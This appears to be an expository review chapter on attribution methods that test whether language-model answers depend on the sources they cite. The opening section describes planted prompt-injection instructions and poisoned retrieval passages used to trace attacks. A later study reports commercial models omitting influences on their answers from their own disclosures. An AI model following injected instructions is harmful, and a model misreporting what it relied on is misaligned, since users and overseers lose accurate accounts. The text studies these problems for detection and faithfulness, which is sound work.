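The cause of an ordinary answer is rarely known, but experimenters can create a known cause by planting text that makes the model write something it otherwise would not. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, did this in two ways. In some tests, they took a long document and inserted, at five random places, an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. In others, they added five false passages for each question to the collection that the search system used. They then used each method to pick out the five pieces of text most responsible for the output.

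AttnTrace modifies average attention in two ways. First, it averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each piece of text, because most of the attention within a piece falls on a few tokens, often full stops, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these tokens gather information from the whole sentence. Second, it reduces the effect of repetition. If a head scores m tokens identically, each can receive at most 1/m of its attention, so five copies of an instruction make each copy look less important. AttnTrace therefore draws 40% of the pieces at random, scores them, and averages the scores over 30 such draws.

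The table gives precision, the share of the named pieces that were planted. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and each range covers three datasets.

| Method | Planted instructions | Planted false passages | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to cite | 0.21–0.25 | 0.61–0.74 | 0.7–3.4 |
| Plain average attention | 0.72–0.81 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.7–3.3 |
| AT2 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.60–0.66 | 1.1–4.0 |
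| ContextCite | 0.72–0.90 | 0.74–0.83 | 102–648 |
| Giving the model one piece at a time | 0.94–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 1.8–5.4 |
| AttnTrace | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 | 5.8–44 |

AttnTrace had the highest precision on all six datasets and was much faster than ContextCite, which relies on many ablations. AttnTrace's lead was small for planted instructions. One copy of the instruction was enough to produce the output, so giving the model each piece alone and measuring how probable the output was worked almost as well, and was faster. AT2 did worse than plain averaging on the false passages. Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated texts diluted its attention scores and that its coefficients did not fit the new task.

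They also removed the pieces of text that AttnTrace identified and ran the models again. With three planted texts per question, the success rates of six kinds of injected instruction fell from between 57% and 86% to between 1% and 3%. For four attacks with planted passages, the rates fell from between 32% and 56% to at most 6%, about the same as with no attack.

Some of these tests involved commercial models whose attention weights are not public. For GPT-5, Wang and colleagues fed its output to the small Llama model and used Llama's attention instead. Removing the pieces of text identified this way reduced the success rate of the injected instructions from 60% to 0%. Llama's attention weights cannot be a record of what happened inside GPT-5, yet they identified text that GPT-5's output depended on. Such a score therefore deserves trust to the extent that it predicts the effect of removing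 text, not because attention is part of the computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies the same standard to written reasoning. It evaluates scores for earlier reasoning steps, including some based on attention, by removing the highest-ranked steps and measuring how much less probable a later step becomes.

Planted texts are easy to trace, however, because attackers write them to override everything else in the input. An ordinary answer may draw a little on several passages and a little on memory. AttnTrace also returns a fixed number of pieces, so it will return five even when none was responsible.

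### Raising attention to see whether behaviour follows

If attention weights show what a model relies on, raising the weight on useful words should change what the model does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports a test of this idea with articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. The hypothesis was that these tokens relay context across a sentence, so more attention to them should help a model predict words that depend on earlier text. The experimenters added a constant to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers, before normalizing the scores into weights that add up to 1.

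At the strongest setting, average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%. In one model, for example, it went from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The percentages are relative increases in that average, not the share of all attention that moved.

The models' behaviour mostly did not change as predicted. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model showed no significant improvement. OPT-1.3B, which is similar in size to that Llama model, did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over longer ones, with a net effect near zero. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model got worse, though that result rests on only two runs. The experimenters conclude that these words matter through the information stored at their positions, not through the attention they receive. In support, they note that inserting a new comma at a clause boundary often reduced the loss in prediction compared with inserting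 a random word. A comma adds a new position that can collect information, while extra attention only draws more on existing positions.

The test has two weaknesses. The experimenters confirmed the rise in attention only for words five tokens back, but many of the expected improvements that did not appear were at distances of 40 tokens or more. The rise was also only about a fifth, although the strongest setting should multiply a favoured token's weight by about 7.4 relative to other tokens. Such a small rise is hard to explain unless the favoured tokens already had most of the attention.

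A second experiment tested whether models whose attention fades faster with distance are worse at retrieving facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model had lost 90% of its attention and ranked the right name first in 58.5% of trials, while OPT-1.3B had lost 82% and did so in 84%. The model whose attention faded more did worse, as fading attention would predict, but the paper wrongly presents this result as the opposite of that prediction. Both models retrieved facts more accurately at 80 tokens than at 10 although their attention had fallen, which is better evidence for the paper's conclusion. This comparison is also imperfect, because the spacing between the facts grew along with the distance.

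Raising attention in every head also ignores the differences between heads that AT2 depends on. If only some heads carry useful information from a word, a uniform increase also strengthens many that don't, and it changes the weights that the rest of the model was trained with. The null results count against treating average attention as a measure of use, but they are much weaker evidence about the particular heads whose weights predict the effect of removing a source.

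## How is a source tested by removing it?

Some attention scores deserve trust because they predict how removing text from a model's input changes its output. One can also measure that effect directly by removing the text. For a single source, this takes two runs of the model, one with the source and one without it.

### The procedure

Suppose a model has answered a question from several passages and has attached a citation to one of its sentences. A tester who wants to know which passages the sentence depended on can proceed as follows:

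1. Save the question, the instructions, the passages and the full answer, and choose the claim to test.
2. Compute the claim's probability with every passage present. This does not require a new answer. The tester gives the model the original input, followed by its answer up to the claim, reads off the probability of each token of the claim in turn, and multiplies these probabilities.
3. Delete one passage together with its title, leave everything else as it was, and compute the probability of the same claim again.
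4. Put the passage back and repeat step 3 for each of the others.

This is a leave-one-out test. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a source s as a difference of logarithms:

drop(s) = log p(claim | all sources) − log p(claim | all sources except s)

For example, the claim might have a probability of 0.90 with all the passages and 0.85 without the cited one, a drop in log-probability of log(0.90/0.85) = 0.06. Removing one of the uncited passages might lower the probability to 0.20, a drop of log(0.90/0.20) = 1.50. These are natural logarithms, so the drops are in nats, and a drop of 0.69 nats means the probability has halved. In the *ContextCite* experiments, Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it changed the probability by at least a factor of two. By that standard, this claim depended on the uncited passage and not on the cited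 one.

The drop depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a fall from 0.018 to 0.017 also comes to 0.06 nats. For this reason, the probabilities are worth reporting as well. Long claims need particular care because small changes add up. If each of 20 tokens becomes only 5% less probable, the log-probability of the whole sentence drops by 1.03 nats.

One remedy is to measure only the words that carry the fact. Abbas and colleagues tested this while trying to tell claims that came from memory from claims that followed the passages. They removed all the passages at once and measured the change over either the whole sentence or only the disputed value. They scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random claim of one kind above a random claim of the other, where 0.5 is chance. Measuring only the disputed value scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.67 for the whole sentence.

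### When a service gives no probabilities

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that companies that offer a model only through an online interface typically do not let users compute the probability of a given text. The tester can instead sample new answers and count how often the claim reappears.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) test sources that point to a known answer by removing them. They ask the question once with the source present, then four times without it. They call the source influential if the model gives the source's answer the first time and at most once in the four reruns. They call it non-influential if the answer comes back in three or four reruns, or if the model didn't give it the first time. If the answer comes back in exactly two, they leave the case unscored. A second model judges whether two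 answers match, so different wording doesn't count as a different answer.

Four reruns are enough to detect large effects. If the same answer returns with a probability of 0.20 after the removal, the rule labels the source influential 82% of the time. If the probability is 0.85, the rule labels the source non-influential 89% of the time. At 0.5, each label has a 31% chance. Small effects require far more sampling: an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 0.90 and 0.85 at the usual 5% significance level takes roughly 700 answers with the source and 700 without it.

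Sampling can also be used to estimate the missing probabilities. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which addresses the separate problem of identifying which model wrote a text, estimates a token's probability as the share of samples in which it comes next. This creates a problem for a removal test when a token never appears in the samples, because its estimated probability is zero, which has no finite logarithm.

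A less demanding option is to compare the wording of the answers. When a model gives no probabilities, *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases two texts share. This score can mislead, because it drops when an answer makes the same claim in new words but barely changes when "21 yards" becomes "27 yards".

### Controls

The probability of a claim can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with the information in the deleted source. Four controls help to rule them out, much as the run without planted words did for the planting test:

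- Run the unchanged input again. Sampled answers vary anyway, and even computed probabilities can move a little. Liu and colleagues got slightly different scores from two ways of doing the same calculation, because of rounding. An effect no larger than this variation is not evidence of dependence.
- Remove an uncited source of similar length. Deleting any passage shortens the input and shifts the rest of the text. It is best to try several such sources, since an uncited one may turn out to matter, as in the example above.
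- Reword the source but keep its facts. If the claim becomes as improbable as it did after the deletion, it depended on the source's wording more than on its information.
- Sample several new answers after the removal and read them. The model may still make the claim in other words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) warns that the probability of the original wording then drops sharply even though the idea has survived.

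### ContextCite

Leave-one-out needs one run per source, so it takes many runs when each sentence is a source. In one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang and colleagues used, the average context had 166 sentences and the longest had 872. Their method, ContextCite, removes many sources at once and then estimates how much each one mattered.

ContextCite removes sources at random, as AT2 does, but for the specific answer being tested. It keeps each source with probability one half, records the probability p of the original claim, and typically does this 32 times. It then fits a linear model to the results and uses that model's weights as the scores.

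For d sources the linear model is

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if source i was in the input and 0 if it was not, wᵢ is its score, and b is a constant. The left-hand side is called the logit. A probability must lie between 0 and 1, but the logit, like a sum of weights, can take any value. In the worked example, the logit is 2.20 with all the passages, 1.73 without the cited one and −1.39 without the uncited one. The two passages would therefore get weights of about 0.46 and 3.58. If their effects add up, removing both should lower the logit to −1.85, a probability of 0.14.

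ContextCite can estimate the weights from fewer runs than there are sources because it assumes that most sources do not matter. It fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. When only k of the d sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with k × log(d), so it depends much more on how many sources the model used than on how many it received. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences. Thirty-two runs would not normally be enough to estimate 98 weights, but here they were enough to show that two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The actual probabilities fell into four clusters, according to which of the two sentences were present, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the separate effects.

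Attribution with 32 runs still takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer. The runs can be done in parallel, and the same runs can be used to attribute every sentence of the answer. A user can also fit the weights on all but a few of the runs and check whether the weights predict the results of those few.

### How to score the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite with two measures, which they used again for their method of weighting attention heads. The top-k drop is the fall in the claim's log-probability after removing the k sources with the highest scores:

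top-k drop = log p(claim | all sources) − log p(claim | all sources except the k highest-scoring)

If one method's top five sources cause a larger drop than another's, it has found a more important set.

The linear datamodeling score evaluates the whole ranking of sources. The tester removes random sets of sources and records the claim's probability each time, along with a prediction made by adding up the scores of the remaining sources. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the probabilities. For example, if three sources have scores of 3.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the claim should be more probable with the first and third (3.7) than with the second and third (0.6). If every such ordering is right, the linear datamodeling score is 1.

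Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and the smaller Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of questions and one of news articles to summarise. With 32 runs per answer, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, average attention, gradients, and a measure of similarity in meaning. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini. For k = 1, no method can beat leave-one-out on the top-k drop, because leave-one-out measures that drop directly for every source. ContextCite does better than leave-one-out on larger sets of sources and needs less computation. Its linear datamodeling scores were lower when the sources were single words, perhaps because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

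Both measures favour methods that learn from removals, as ContextCite does. That is reasonable for finding what the answer depended on. But *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) points out that both are based on the likelihood of the original answer and do not directly evaluate whether it is correct. A method can score highly for tracing a false claim to the passage that caused it.

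### Methods that need less computation

Liu and colleagues looked for faster ways to get leave-one-out results. The text before the deleted source is the same in every run, so the software can store the model's calculations for that text and reuse them, which made the test about 1.6 times as fast. They also removed whole paragraphs first, then tested single sentences only within the paragraphs that mattered most. The drop for a paragraph had a correlation of 0.97 with the sum of the drops for its sentences.

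The largest speedup came from using a smaller model of the same family to score an answer written by the large model. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Combining the shortcuts made the test more than 300 times as fast. Accuracy here means agreement with full leave-one-out scores, so the fast version also reproduces any errors in those scores.

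TracLLM searches for a fixed number of texts responsible for the output, usually five. With 200 texts in the input, it starts with eight groups of 25, scores each group and keeps the five with the highest scores. It splits these in half, scores the ten new groups, keeps five again, and continues until each group is a single text, which takes six rounds of scoring. It scores the groups by removing each one in turn, by giving the model each one alone, and by adding them to an empty input in random order and recording how much each one raises the probability of the output. It keeps the highest of each group's three scores.

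TracLLM uses random orders because some answers need two texts together. If one text states that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. Whichever text comes second in the order gets the credit, because it completes the argument. TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a group's increases, so that orders in which the other text had not yet appeared do not lower the group's score.

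Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on long documents with planted instructions, as in the *AttnTrace* experiments. Of the texts that TracLLM identified, 94% to 98% contained planted material, a larger share than for ContextCite with a similar amount of computation. For leave-one-out, the share was only 17% to 21%, because when one copy was removed, the remaining copies were enough to produce the output. TracLLM was slow, taking six to eleven minutes per output on these documents.

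Two other methods reduce the number of runs. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose each new subset based on earlier results instead of at random. Their method needed up to 30% fewer runs to produce attributions that were at least as good. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that one can estimate the leave-one-out effect of every token with a number of model calls that does not depend on the length of the input. For an error of about ε, the number of calls grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε.

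The proof assumes that the joint effects of many tokens shrink fast enough, a condition called stability. The method also needs access to the model's internals, because it gradually masks attention to tokens instead of deleting them. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with stability in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but that is far from a test on the models most people use.

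### Keeping only the source, or changing a fact in it

Removal shows whether a claim becomes less probable without a source. Two companion tests address different questions.

| Change to the input | Question |
|---|---|
| Remove the source | Is the claim less probable without it, given everything else the model has? |
| Keep only the source | Is it enough for the model to make the claim? |
| Change a fact in the source | Does the claim follow the source's version of the fact? |

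Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, pair the first two. Necessity is the log-probability drop after removing everything the model cited for a statement. Sufficiency is the change when only the cited text remains:

sufficiency = log p(claim | cited text only) − log p(claim | all sources)

Suppose the claim in the worked example has a probability of 0.30 when only the cited passage is present. The passage's sufficiency is log(0.30/0.90) = −1.10, and adding its necessity of 0.06 gives a total of −1.04. If the probability is 0.88 when only the uncited passage is present, that passage has a sufficiency of −0.02 and a total of 1.48, so it would have been the better citation.

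Chuang and colleagues used this total to choose among ten sampled citations for each statement, which raised a combined score for citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. A separate model based that score on how well the citations supported the statements, so choosing citations by dependence also improved support. The researchers had to limit the length of the citations because the model being tested could otherwise have cited too many sentences.

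A sufficiency test needs one more control, a run with no sources. Without it, a tester may credit the source with something the model already knew. Abbas and colleagues tested six models and found that, for 10% to 60% of the claims that had followed the passages, the model could state the original value without any passages. A source can also matter without being sufficient. Wang and colleagues planted two texts that produced the output only together. In the documents with planted instructions, scoring each text alone found 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%.

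The main practical difficulty with a fact-change test, such as the earlier test with false values, is finding every copy of the fact. At first Abbas and colleagues edited the passages but not their titles, so a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" might have read the title, but the test counted the answer as memory. Depending on the model, 31% to 95% of the claims first attributed to memory still had the true value visible in a title or the question. Editing the titles and dropping questions that contained the value roughly halved the measured rates.

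The study changed the value in every passage, so its results show only whether the claim followed the passages as a whole. Editing a single passage could show which one the claim followed, but the passages would then disagree and the model would have to choose between them. The test also needs a fact that software can replace. About 70% of the answers in the study's main dataset contained a suitable number, compared with only 16.5% in a dataset of long explanations.

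Removing a passage and changing a fact in it can give different verdicts on the same claims. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, leave-one-out scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67 at telling claims from memory apart from claims from the passages. ContextCite, tested on one model, reached 0.51. Abbas and colleagues explain that deleting a passage removes the evidence for every possible value at once, whereas inserting a false value forces the model to choose. After a deletion, the model may produce the same value from another passage or from memory. This comparison treated the fact-change labels as the truth, but they are imperfect too, and the majority verdict of three human annotators agreed with them on 83% of 116 answers. Still, a small drop after a removal is weak evidence that the claim came from memory.

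### Repeating the test on new questions

A careful removal test covers one claim in one answer to one input, so it does not show whether a system usually relies on the sources it cites or usually ignores them. The results of Abbas and colleagues varied with the set-up. For the model with the 8.2% rate mentioned earlier, memory accounted for only 2.4% of claims on the QAMPARI questions, though that figure rests on three claims. Memory's share also rose from 5.4% to 12.6% when they put four worked examples in the prompt instead of none. Changing the number of retrieved passages from one to ten made no clear difference.

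Testers also make choices, such as where to set a threshold, and may settle on whatever works for the questions they have. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by choosing their settings on one set of questions and evaluating once on another. After fixing the method, they drew a third, larger set. They also calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions, which is the right unit because rerunning one question many times doesn't show how the results would differ on other questions.

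When a study has few questions, it helps to recalculate the results with each one left out in turn. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) did this in an audit of AI agents that used five questions. The six main effects kept their direction and stayed clearly above zero whichever question was left out. But for one of them, an increase in citations of misinformation, a second statistical test became inconclusive when either of two questions was removed (p = 0.065 and p = 0.089). A weaker effect, which had not passed the main test, was distinguishable from zero in only one of the five recalculations.

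## Do answers depend on the sources that models name?

Removing sources and checking whether the answer changes can show whether a model correctly named the sources behind its answer. The model may name a source that made no difference or leave out one that did. Researchers have looked for both errors with suggestions from users, retrieved passages and legal authorities. Which error is more common depends on the kind of source and on how the prompt asks the model to report it.

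### Suggestions from users

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues put 1,708 questions to eleven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. About half the questions were trivia and half were about common misconceptions. With each question, the user tentatively suggested an answer, which was correct in one run and wrong in another. The prompt told the model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

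They then applied the four-rerun rule from the last section, which counts a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was included and at most once in four reruns without it.

Their main measure, balanced accuracy, is the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

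A model that credits every suggestion, credits none or decides at random scores 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, and the table gives the scores of six.

| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
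| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had changed their answers. The other two, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5, credited more of them, but also many suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues also checked the rest of the response in a sample of cases where the closing line named nothing. Among the cases where a suggestion had changed the answer, they found a disclosure in at most 3%.

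Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to influential and non-influential cases, but influential ones were rare. Wrong suggestions were influential for 0.6% to 5.9% of the trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of the questions about misconceptions. Claude Opus 5.5 had only 126 influential cases in more than 3,000 answers. It failed to credit the suggestion in 90% of those cases, but because so few suggestions were influential, its answer of "none" was wrong only about 3% to 4% of the time. GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, but only about one in six of the suggestions it credited had been influential. These proportions would change with harder questions, where suggestions would probably be influential more often.

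The test with all eleven models used suggestions from users, not retrieved passages, so it doesn't show how often these models' citations are faithful. A smaller test suggests that results for one kind of text might not carry over to another. Zhou and colleagues gave eight of the models a note in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that come before the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had credited 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers. When the note was labelled as an answer key, the model credited it in 92% of the 40 cases where it influenced the answer and in none of the others. When the note stated the answer as context, the model credited it almost every time, whether or not it had influenced the answer.

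### Passages and search agents

The evidence on retrieved passages so far comes from smaller or fewer models. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 200 science questions, each with a passage that argued for a wrong answer. The model credited the passage 98% of the time when the passage influenced its answer, and 65% of the time when it didn't. The same model had credited at most 6% of influential user suggestions. It therefore tended to omit suggestions that influenced its answers and to credit passages too often.

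In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested agents that search a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other items connected by labelled links. The agents followed links, read the text attached to some items and then answered with citations. They typically visited ten to twelve items and cited about two.

The test had 30 questions that required combining several facts. Terrenzi and colleagues dropped five that the underlying model could answer without the graph. For each of the other 25, they changed the graph and ran the agent again. They tried three versions of the agent. One could cite freely, one had to submit its evidence before its answer, and one could cite only items it had visited. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

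| Change to the graph | Free citation | Evidence first | Visited items only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 80 | 72 |
| Remove the cited items | 36 | 32 | 40 |
| Remove as many uncited items at random | 84 | 76 | 80 |
| Keep only the cited items | 68 | 28 | 24 |
| Keep all items but block the text of uncited ones | 72 | 60 | 64 |
| Remove items visited but not cited | 68 | 68 | 60 |

Removing the cited items changed 68% to 76% of the answers, while removing random items changed 31% to 36%. At least some answers therefore depended on the cited items. Random removal is an important control because a search agent may take different steps on each run, which alone can change its answer.

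The citations also seem to have been incomplete, though this evidence is less clear. Two of the agents did very badly when only the cited items remained, but regained most of the lost accuracy when the other items and their links were restored without their text. They may have needed the uncited items mainly to reach the evidence. Removing the items the agents had visited but not cited lowered accuracy by 8 to 12 points, which is only two or three answers out of 25.

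The agent that submitted its evidence first did not give more complete citations. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 28% when it had only the items it cited, a much larger drop than for the agent that cited freely. The evidence-first agent had already seen everything it visited, unlike a model that writes from selected evidence alone.

In *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, Cai and Cai (2026) also found that missing citations were the larger problem. They changed values in passages that a search agent had read and checked whether its answers changed to match. Only 1.5% of the citations were decorative (the answer did not depend on the cited passage), but the agent did not cite 20.7% of the passages its answers depended on. They tested only one model and changed only years. The questions also required several pieces of evidence, which makes them harder to answer from memory, so decorative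 citations may be more common on simple questions.

A reader cannot detect this kind of omission by checking each citation against its source, because every cited passage may support the answer and have influenced it even if the model left out another passage that was just as important.

### A perfect citation score in one example

*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes an answer whose citations exactly matched the reference list but not the results of a removal test. The question was whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model received ten passages, answered correctly that both were American, and cited the two passages the benchmark lists as evidence.

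Faizan and Alharthi then removed each passage in turn and generated a new answer. They gave each passage an influence score:

score = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

Both changes range from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). According to these scores, one of the two cited passages and seven of the eight uncited passages were influential.

This example is weak evidence that the model relied on the uncited passages. The score counts any change of wording, even if the answer is still "yes". The average score here was 0.97, so the new answers shared almost no words with the original. For ten passages to average 0.97, even the lowest-scoring one must have scored at least about 0.65. Removing the cited passage that counted as uninfluential therefore also changed most of the output.

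The threshold adds to the problem. Faizan and Alharthi set it at each question's median score or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. When the median is above the minimum, at least half of the passages count as influential, however large or small their effects are. Two controls from the last section would have helped: rerunning the unchanged input and checking whether the answer still made the same claim.

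The model was also small (3 billion parameters), and the instructions limited it to two citations. Faizan and Alharthi tested 7,405 questions in total but switched off removal for that run to save computation. The example shows that a perfect match with reference citations and a removal test can disagree, but not how often they do.

### A lower count after deletion

Removal tests can also show that a first count of misattributed answers was too high. In *CiteShade*, Guo (2026) counted wrong answers that cited a source containing no evidence for them, and found 13 in one test condition, 6 in another and 13 in a third. Some other source may not have caused all of these errors.

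Guo checked this by deleting each source in turn and measuring how much the probabilities of possible answers changed, excluding citation markers. A source that contained the error had the largest effect in only 8, 2 and 5 of the answers, respectively. In 7 of the last 13, the cited source had the largest effect, even though it did not support the answer.

Those seven citations would fail a support check but pass a removal test, as can happen when a model misreads a source. The numbers are too small to estimate how common this is, but they show why counting unsupported citations can't tell us how many answers came from something other than the cited source.

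### Legal authorities

In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested whether language models' verdicts depend on the legal authority they name, such as a statute or precedent. They kept the facts of a case the same, replaced the authority and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, a model decided whether the facts violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, and then whether the same facts violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

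The tests used seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, though not every test included all seven. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of their outputs. Their verdicts changed in 0% to 76.7% of cases, depending on the model and task.

| Task | What changed | Verdict changed, all cases | Verdict changed, cases where it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | Article of the Convention | 31.0–65.5% | 21.4–53.3% |
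| US Supreme Court opinions | Area of law in question | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| Confidentiality agreements | Obligation in question | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |
| Holdings of US court decisions | Name of the cited precedent | 0–21.7% | – |

Each percentage for a single model is based on about 30 cases or fewer, so the uncertainty is large. For example, one model changed its verdict in 33.3% of the cases comparing Articles 8 and 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.8% to 51.9%.

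Rewording a question also changes some verdicts. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, five models changed 13.8% to 23.3% of their verdicts. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 had changed 31.0% to 58.6% of the same models' verdicts, so rewording had between a third and a half of that effect.

The high naming rates are poor evidence that the verdicts depended on the named authorities, because the models named an authority almost regardless of how they then reached a verdict. The prompt told them to name the authority they relied on, and in most of the tasks the question already contained it. The models usually restated it in their first sentence. The naming rates are poor evidence even if the verdicts depended on the authorities more than the second set of percentages suggests.

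A model may have used an authority even if its verdict stays the same when that authority is replaced, because different authorities can lead to the same verdict. For example, if the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, the correct verdict is "no violation" under both. Sadhu and colleagues therefore ran a second test on cases where the correct verdicts differ. A model that always judged correctly would change its verdict in all of these cases, but the models they tested did so in only 21.4% to 66.7% of them.

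Mistakes about the law can lower this rate too. Suppose a model takes each authority into account but judges correctly only with probability *a*, and its two judgments are independent. The verdicts then differ if both are right or both are wrong:

P(verdicts differ) = a² + (1 − a)²

At 80% accuracy, this comes to 68%. For the confidentiality agreements, the models' accuracies of 57.7% to 76.7% imply rates of 51% to 64%, close to the observed 50.0% to 66.7%. Ordinary mistakes could explain that result even if no model disregarded the obligation in question, but the result rests on only 10 to 12 cases per model.

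The court cases are harder to explain this way. The same calculation predicts that models would change 50% to 80% of their verdicts in the human rights cases and 61% to 87% in the Supreme Court opinions, but every model changed its verdict less often than its accuracy implies. The calculation is rough, because the accuracies come from a different sample of cases and cover only one of the two authorities. Still, it suggests that some verdicts depended more on the facts, or on a general preference for one answer, than on the article or area of law the model was asked about.

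The other reason applies to the task with the lowest rates, in which the model had to choose which of five holdings fitted a text. Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the rest of the text alone, which they could do in 24 of the 30 cases. A court's opinion often explains what a precedent decided, so the text may still have contained the reasoning that the model needed. A lawyer given the same altered text might well choose the same holding. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that the name was often not needed.

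### Rewarding citations that pass a removal test

Khan and Bhuyan found that search agents rewarded mainly for correct answers moved their citations to copied words about as often as the model they started from. Two other projects have used the results of removal tests as a training signal.

Chuang and colleagues built SelfCite around the measures of necessity and sufficiency described in the last section. When the two are added, the probability of the claim with all sources present cancels out:

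reward = log p(claim | cited text only) − log p(claim | all text except the cited text)

The reward is high if the model would be more likely to make the claim from the cited text alone than from everything else. In one example, the model had to cite three sentences of a government report for a statement about privacy law. The correct set earned a reward of 0.578. A set that replaced one of these sentences with an irrelevant one earned slightly less, 0.547.

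Sampling ten citations for each statement and choosing the best takes extra computation for every answer, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce the better citations directly. They used about 2,000 questions to make pairs of outputs with identical statements, one with the model's original citations and one with the highest-scoring ones, and trained the model to prefer the second. This raised the score for citation recall and precision from 73.8 to 77.9 without any sampling, about as much as choosing the best of ten had. Combining the two methods raised it to 79.1.

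The highest-scoring citations tend to be a little longer, so training can teach a model to cite more text instead of better text. When Chuang and colleagues did nothing to prevent this, the average citation grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and the score on one set of questions fell from 64.1 to 60.5. To prevent it, they added random nearby sentences to the shorter original citations so that length no longer distinguished the two versions, and the score on those questions rose to 71.5. But when they used 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew even longer and the score fell back to 64.4.

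These scores measure support, so they don't show that the trained model's citations identify what its answers depended on. Showing this would require removal tests on the trained model's own citations for new questions.

### Training a model to report what removal would show

Zhou and colleagues trained models to report dependence directly. Their method, CREDIT, changes only the line at the end of an answer:

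1. The model answers a question that comes with a source, and ends with a line naming what it relied on.
2. The researchers use the four-rerun rule to find out whether the source was influential.
3. They replace the closing line. If the source was influential, the new line names it and states that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, the line says "none".
4. They train the model further on the corrected outputs.

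The procedure needs no human labels. The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results from a tool and answers from another AI system. Each model then reported on user suggestions for 500 trivia questions not seen in training. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy before and after CREDIT.

| Model | All answers | Answers that agreed with the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
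| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 → 0.86 | 0.51 → 0.80 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.74 → 0.88 | 0.63 → 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.57 → 0.88 | 0.58 → 0.70 |

The last column is the more demanding test. Over all answers, the simple rule "credit the suggestion whenever the answer matches it" scores 0.76 to 0.89 without any training, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion swayed them. On the set of 1,708 questions, the rule did better than CREDIT for two of the four models that Zhou and colleagues trained. But the rule uses only whether an answer agrees with the suggestion, which readers can already see. Among the agreeing answers, where the rule does no better than chance, CREDIT provides some information about whether the model would have given the same answer anyway.

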